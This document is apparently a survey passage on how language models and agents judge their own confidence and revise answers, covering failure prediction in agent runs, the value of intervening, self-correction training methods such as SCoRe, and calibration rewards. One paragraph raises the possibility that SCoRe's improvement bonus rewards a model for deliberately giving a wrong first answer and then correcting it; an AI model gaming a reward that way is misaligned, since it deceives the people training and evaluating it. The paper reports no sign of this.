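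On long research tasks, confidence becomes informative only near the end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five models that searched the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Stated confidence at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, none of the signals tested exceeded 0.60, and at 90% they were all still below 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help. These signals would also be harder to use in a live system, where the halfway point can't be identified while the run is in progress.

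They attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of plan, and runs averaged 8.5 changes each. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% once it found the right person. The early doubt was reasonable, but it was about searches the agent would soon abandon.

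Li, Yu and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening during the run, although each restart requires another full run.

Bouchard and Chauhan found similar limits when agents used tools over several turns. Across 20 combinations of model and task set, the probability of the agent's first action predicted success with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.69. Asking the model to judge the transcript, or running the task three more times and comparing the outcomes, usually predicted success better. Both methods need a finished run or something close to one.

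### Would acting now change the outcome?

Predicting failure, like detecting a wrong answer, doesn't establish that acting on it would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose measuring the difference that acting would make. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this the intervention advantage:

intervention advantage = expected value of intervening now − expected value of continuing

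A gate that uses the chance of failure to decide whether to pass a task to a stronger model would treat two runs the same even if passing the task on helps in one and hurts in the other. Suppose completing a task is worth 1 and passing it on subtracts 0.2. If two runs each have an 80% chance of failing, continuing is worth 0.2 in both. In the first run, the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time, so passing the task on is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is 0.5 more than continuing. In the second, the agent has already made a mistake that is hard to undo, and the stronger model would succeed only 25% of the time. Passing that task on is worth 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, which is 0.15 less than continuing.

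Whether an action can be undone therefore matters as much as whether it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* contrasts opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong person. For the email, the best time to intervene is before the agent sends it, even though failure looks more certain afterwards.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point, then compared continuing, passing the task to an expert, and quitting. When a predictor estimated more than a 70% chance of failure, passing the task to the expert was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48% of the time.

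The same kind of predictor led to better decisions when it was trained to predict the value of intervening rather than failure. Its decisions fell short of the best option's value by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.51 when it was trained to predict failure. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its average calibration error from 46.3 points to 0.6 but did not improve the decisions.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a system trained on the outcomes of interventions still did better than one triggered by predicted failure. It handed 35% of the tasks to GPT-5.4 and had a 45% success rate, while the system triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and had a 37% success rate. The gains were small on GSM8K and HotpotQA, where the intervention was for the same model to check its work and answer again.

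### When intervening does harm

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate failure predictor (AUROC 0.94) can work badly as a trigger for intervention. When the predictor gave a run more than a 60% chance of failing, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. With MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, success fell from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower. On ALFWorld, where an agent using Qwen3-8B completed 5.8% of tasks, warnings raised this to 8.6%.

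The break-even calculation for single answers also applies to whole runs. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the Qwen3-8B agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. At these rates, intervention helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deployment. But at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks yield only about five successes, so the estimate of harm is very imprecise. The two rates also depend on the trigger, so they hold only for the threshold used in the pilot.

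Li, Duan and colleagues tested where in a run to intervene. They took 1,864 runs and tried four kinds of help, such as advice from a stronger model or a prompt to reflect, at every step except the last, for a total of about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, uncertainty detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but it barely indicated at which step to intervene. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best signal's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of intervening at each one.

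Finding the agent's first error didn't show when to help either. In runs where help could prevent failure, the first error usually came in the last third, but help was most useful in the middle.

A monitor trained on the measured outcomes combines 14 uncertainty signals and limits how many successful runs it interrupts. Agents using it outperformed unassisted agents in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average, and it beat the best of five existing uncertainty triggers in 11. An operator would have to collect the continuations again for each new agent, set of tasks or kind of help.

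## Can training teach a model when and how to revise?

Rewriting the revision prompt mostly affects how readily a model abandons its answers, whether right or wrong. That would explain why *Confidence v.s. Critique* found that prompts that improved the repair rate often worsened the damage rate. A model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones and to produce better answers depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set by training. Further training can improve both rates at once because it can reward the model for keeping right answers and changing wrong ones.

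### Why copying corrections fails

The obvious approach is to train the model to imitate examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, before developing their own method, SCoRe. The table shows results on 500 test problems. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all problems.

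| | First answer (%) | After revision (%) | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Copy the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Copy wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
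| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

When every training example changed a wrong answer to a right one, the model learned little about when to leave an answer alone. With added examples of right answers that stayed right, the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected fewer wrong answers, and in one case it stopped correcting any.

Training examples also contain the errors of the model that generated them, and the trained model makes different errors. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, a Gemini model trained on such pairs repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

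### How SCoRe trains revision

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them against the known solutions, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training therefore uses the model's own current errors. This alone isn't enough to teach revision, because a model can score equally well on the training problems by improving its first answers and never changing them. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts.

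SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. The model can't raise its reward much by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to revise them usefully.

In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second gets a bonus for improvement:

second reward = r₂ + α·(r₂ − r₁)

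Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

This reward could encourage a model to make mistakes on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. The results on MATH show no sign of this, since first answers were 60.0% correct with or without the bonus.

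SCoRe's largest effect was to make the model less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones. The trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. At the original model's rates of both kinds of change, revising every answer would improve accuracy only if first-answer accuracy were below 24%. SCoRe raised that threshold to 86%.

Much of the final improvement came from better first answers, though. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model to answer only once, it got 61.8% right without revision. SCoRe's 64.4% is 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems out of 500, and requires a second response to every problem. SCoRe's accuracy fell to 61.4% without the first stage and to 62.6% without the bonus, but these differences are also small for a test of this size.

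Combining SCoRe's revisions with voting did better than voting alone when both generated 32 solutions per problem. A vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 solutions that had each been revised once raised it by 10.5. A vote by the model trained only to answer once would be another useful baseline.

The ability to revise also carried over to new programming problems. After training on one set of short Python tasks, a Gemini model improved from 52.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval when it revised its programs. It fixed about 25 incorrect programs and broke about 5 correct ones.

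### Learning to check before revising

SCoRe always has the model generate a second response, whereas a model trained with *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks its solution in writing and tries again only if it finds an error. *S²R* first trained models on examples with up to four attempts. The wrong attempts came from each model's own responses, but training made only the checks and the final correct solution more likely, so the models did not learn to copy the mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded either the final answer alone or every solution and check.

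For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after training on examples and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. The first increase is a poor measure of revision, because training on the same amount of long reasoning copied from another model gave 80.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less overall, going from 48.0% to 49.6% and then to 55.0%. But Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B correct more of its wrong answers and change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

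Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for a model to check its first answer. It could solve the problem again and compare answers, or look for evidence that the answer was right without solving it again. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving again caught 57% of wrong answers and rejected 9% of right ones, while looking for evidence caught 68% and rejected 17%. They chose the second method because its verdicts were more balanced. But the ratio of the first rate to the second was 6.4 for solving again and 4.0 for looking for evidence, so solving again would be better for deciding when to revise if the model is usually right.

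*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check each solution by generating either a marker that ends the response or one that starts a revision. Training first teaches this choice, using the model's right and wrong solutions, and then teaches the model to follow a wrong solution with a right one. Both stages use pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 28.1% on GSM8K when it learned when to revise and how to revise in separate stages, compared with 22.6% when it learned both at once. Training in stages also raised the AUROC of its stop-or-revise choice from 0.71 to 0.76. Training the model on its own correct solutions, without teaching it to revise, gave 26.2% accuracy. These scores are low because Lee and colleagues started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version scored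 48.6% before ReVISE training and 52.3% afterwards.

ReVISE also uses the model's confidence when voting, weighting each answer by the probability the model gave to stopping after it. If two sampled answers are 41, with stopping probabilities of 0.4 each, and one is 42, with 0.9, then 42 wins by 0.9 to 0.8. With eight samples per question, this method scored 33.9% on GSM8K, compared with 33.2% for an ordinary vote, a difference of about nine questions.

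When the model chose to revise, revision was more accurate than stopping or making a fresh attempt. However, the comparison may favour revision, because the fresh attempt used random sampling while the revision used the most likely token at each step.

### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models already check their work before they answer, often with phrases such as "Wait, let me check" that look like corrections. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured whether these are actual corrections. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

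More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, partly because many first answers were already right. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These measurements exclude any error that a model notices before it reaches its first answer.

Even so, when Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, while token use fell by 30%. Using a classifier to determine from the question whether to allow more reflection recovered 0.9 percentage points of accuracy and reduced the token saving to 24.5%.

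They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training on more successful corrections didn't help either, as the models followed a wrong answer with a right one about 4% to 6% of the time whether none or all of the examples were successful corrections. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that having a model copy corrections is a poor way to teach it to correct itself.

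In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to check more than a million responses from small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning for changes of strategy. Only about 6% contained one, and these responses were generally less accurate. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since hard problems could lead to both a change of strategy and a wrong answer.

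*The Value Axis* (2026) found at least one phrase from a list that included "Wait" and "Hmm" in 35% of attempts at AIME problems. But such phrases don't always mark a change of direction. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a model that writes "wait" before a jump in the probability of the answer is often still exploring, while one that writes it afterwards is usually checking or restating a solution.

Reflection can also fail after it starts. In tests of Qwen3-8B, *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed very few errors. The model sometimes began to re-examine a step but then continued with the same reasoning, or corrected something superficial and missed the underlying mistake.

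Some models seem to change their answers more productively. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states instead of written text. In 32% of cases, the model's leading answer changed after staying the same for at least three steps, and 52% of these changes led to the right answer. But these changes happened before the model gave an answer, so they are closer to choosing among options than to revising a finished solution.

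### Can internal signals predict a useful change?

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's activations just before the word "wait" that influence how the model reconsiders. Changing these features could make it start again, recall earlier knowledge or double-check its work.

A signal can prompt a model to reconsider an answer without predicting whether the correction will succeed. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) inserted readings of how well a solution was going into the model's text. Depending on the condition, 3.8% to 46.7% of a Qwen model's continuations and 17.3% to 92.3% of a Llama model's contained words such as "mistake" or "recalculate". The models could respond to an external doubt signal but were poor at producing a useful one themselves.

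d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that spontaneous changes of strategy were not reliably helpful even when the entropy of the model's token predictions was high, so entropy was not a reliable guide either. Kumaran and colleagues' internal probe is still the best direct evidence that successful corrections can be predicted, but it was a weak predictor, and they tested it on models that do not reason at length before answering.

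### Does another revision pass still help?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested a separate second pass. They gave the model its first response and added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points, with smaller gains on crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and the second pass worked best when entropy was high. These were small models with plenty of errors to correct. The main one, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 35% of the MATH-500 problems right after training. A fresh attempt of the same length might also have helped.

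Results for larger reasoning models vary. In Zhang's tests on GSM8K, a second pass helped a DeepSeek model but not Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Such differences can't be attributed to reasoning training, because the models also differ in size, training data and how often they reach the length limit.

A better test compares the same model before and after training. Kumar and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, though it was not trained to reason at length. Before training, a second pass lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only a single answer, a second pass lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Training for better first answers made revision less harmful, but not useful.

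The effect of reflection also depends on how often the model would be right without it. On HotpotQA, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that prompted reflection tended to help when most of the model's sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can also improve the doubt signal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a confident wrong answer the same reward as a hesitant one, so it does nothing to discourage overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and use this reward:

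reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model gives 70% as its confidence, it scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it gives 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.40.

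The first term keeps the model trying to answer correctly. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, an answer given with an honest confidence of p gets an average reward of p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher average reward. Some other proper scoring rules don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer that is certain to be wrong can get a higher average reward than an honest guess.

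Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or mathematics. The HotpotQA questions came with passages, but some relevant ones were missing, so low confidence was often justified. The "separate classifier" is a second model trained to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, trained task (%) | AUROC | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy, new tasks (%) | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
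|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7 | 0.54 | 53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 46 |
| HotpotQA: separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 7 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 24 |
| HotpotQA: combined reward | 62.1 | 0.69 | 3 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1 | 0.56 | 39 | 47.8 | 0.53 | 45 |
| Maths: correctness reward | 72.9 | 0.47 | 26 | 52.5 | 0.52 | 49 |
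| Maths: separate classifier | 72.9 | 0.78 | 10 | 52.5 | 0.55 | 33 |
| Maths: combined reward | 72.7 | 0.67 | 10 | 50.9 | 0.60 | 25 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. It also improved how well confidence ranked answers, though the separate classifier ranked them even better on the maths problems.

Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training with the combined reward did. On HotpotQA, the model that was trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 37 points, which fell to 34 when it was prompted to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points even without this analysis.

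Guo and colleagues, who use an equivalent reward for stated confidence, also found that the training method matters. Across five sets of factual questions, training with this reward reduced calibration error from 35.7 to 3.6 points and raised accuracy from 24.5% to 27.4%. Two methods that trained the model to copy target confidence levels lowered accuracy to 21.1% and 22.4%. Training with the reward changed the model's internal activations very little, which suggests that the model mainly learned to express information it already had. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the same combination of correctness and Brier score to reasoning models.

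*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to each confidence level from 0 to 100, and training penalises each level by its squared error multiplied by that probability. This pushes the model towards 0 when an answer is wrong and towards 100 when it is right. Over many similar answers, the penalty is lowest at the level closest to the actual success rate.

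### From better confidence to better revision

These gains partly carry over to new tasks. After training on HotpotQA alone, ConfTuner reduced the average calibration error on four other datasets from 22.6 to 12.5 points for a Llama model, from 31.5 to 25.4 for Qwen, and from 38.0 to 21.0 for Ministral. But Qwen's error on GSM8K barely changed. Damani and colleagues still found errors of 21 to 25 points on new tasks, so an operator would need to check the threshold on questions like those the system will face.

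There is much less evidence that better confidence scores lead to better decisions about revision. Damani and colleagues used confidence scores to weight votes, which improved on an ordinary majority vote, and Guo and colleagues used them to trigger searches. The most direct evidence is from Li and colleagues, who report better self-correction with ConfTuner. To show that such a gain comes from better choices about which answers to revise, an experiment would need to keep the revision step the same and change only the confidence score.

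Training would also have to improve ranking enough to make revision worthwhile. The combined reward's AUROC of 0.68 on new tasks is about the minimum needed for the example model, at 80% accuracy, to gain one point over never revising.

Training the revision step can further reduce how much a gate improves accuracy. After SCoRe training, revising every answer turned only 1.4% of the MATH answers from right to wrong, so a perfect gate could raise accuracy by at most 1.4 points over always revising. It could still save computation by skipping revision for the 60% of first answers that were already right.
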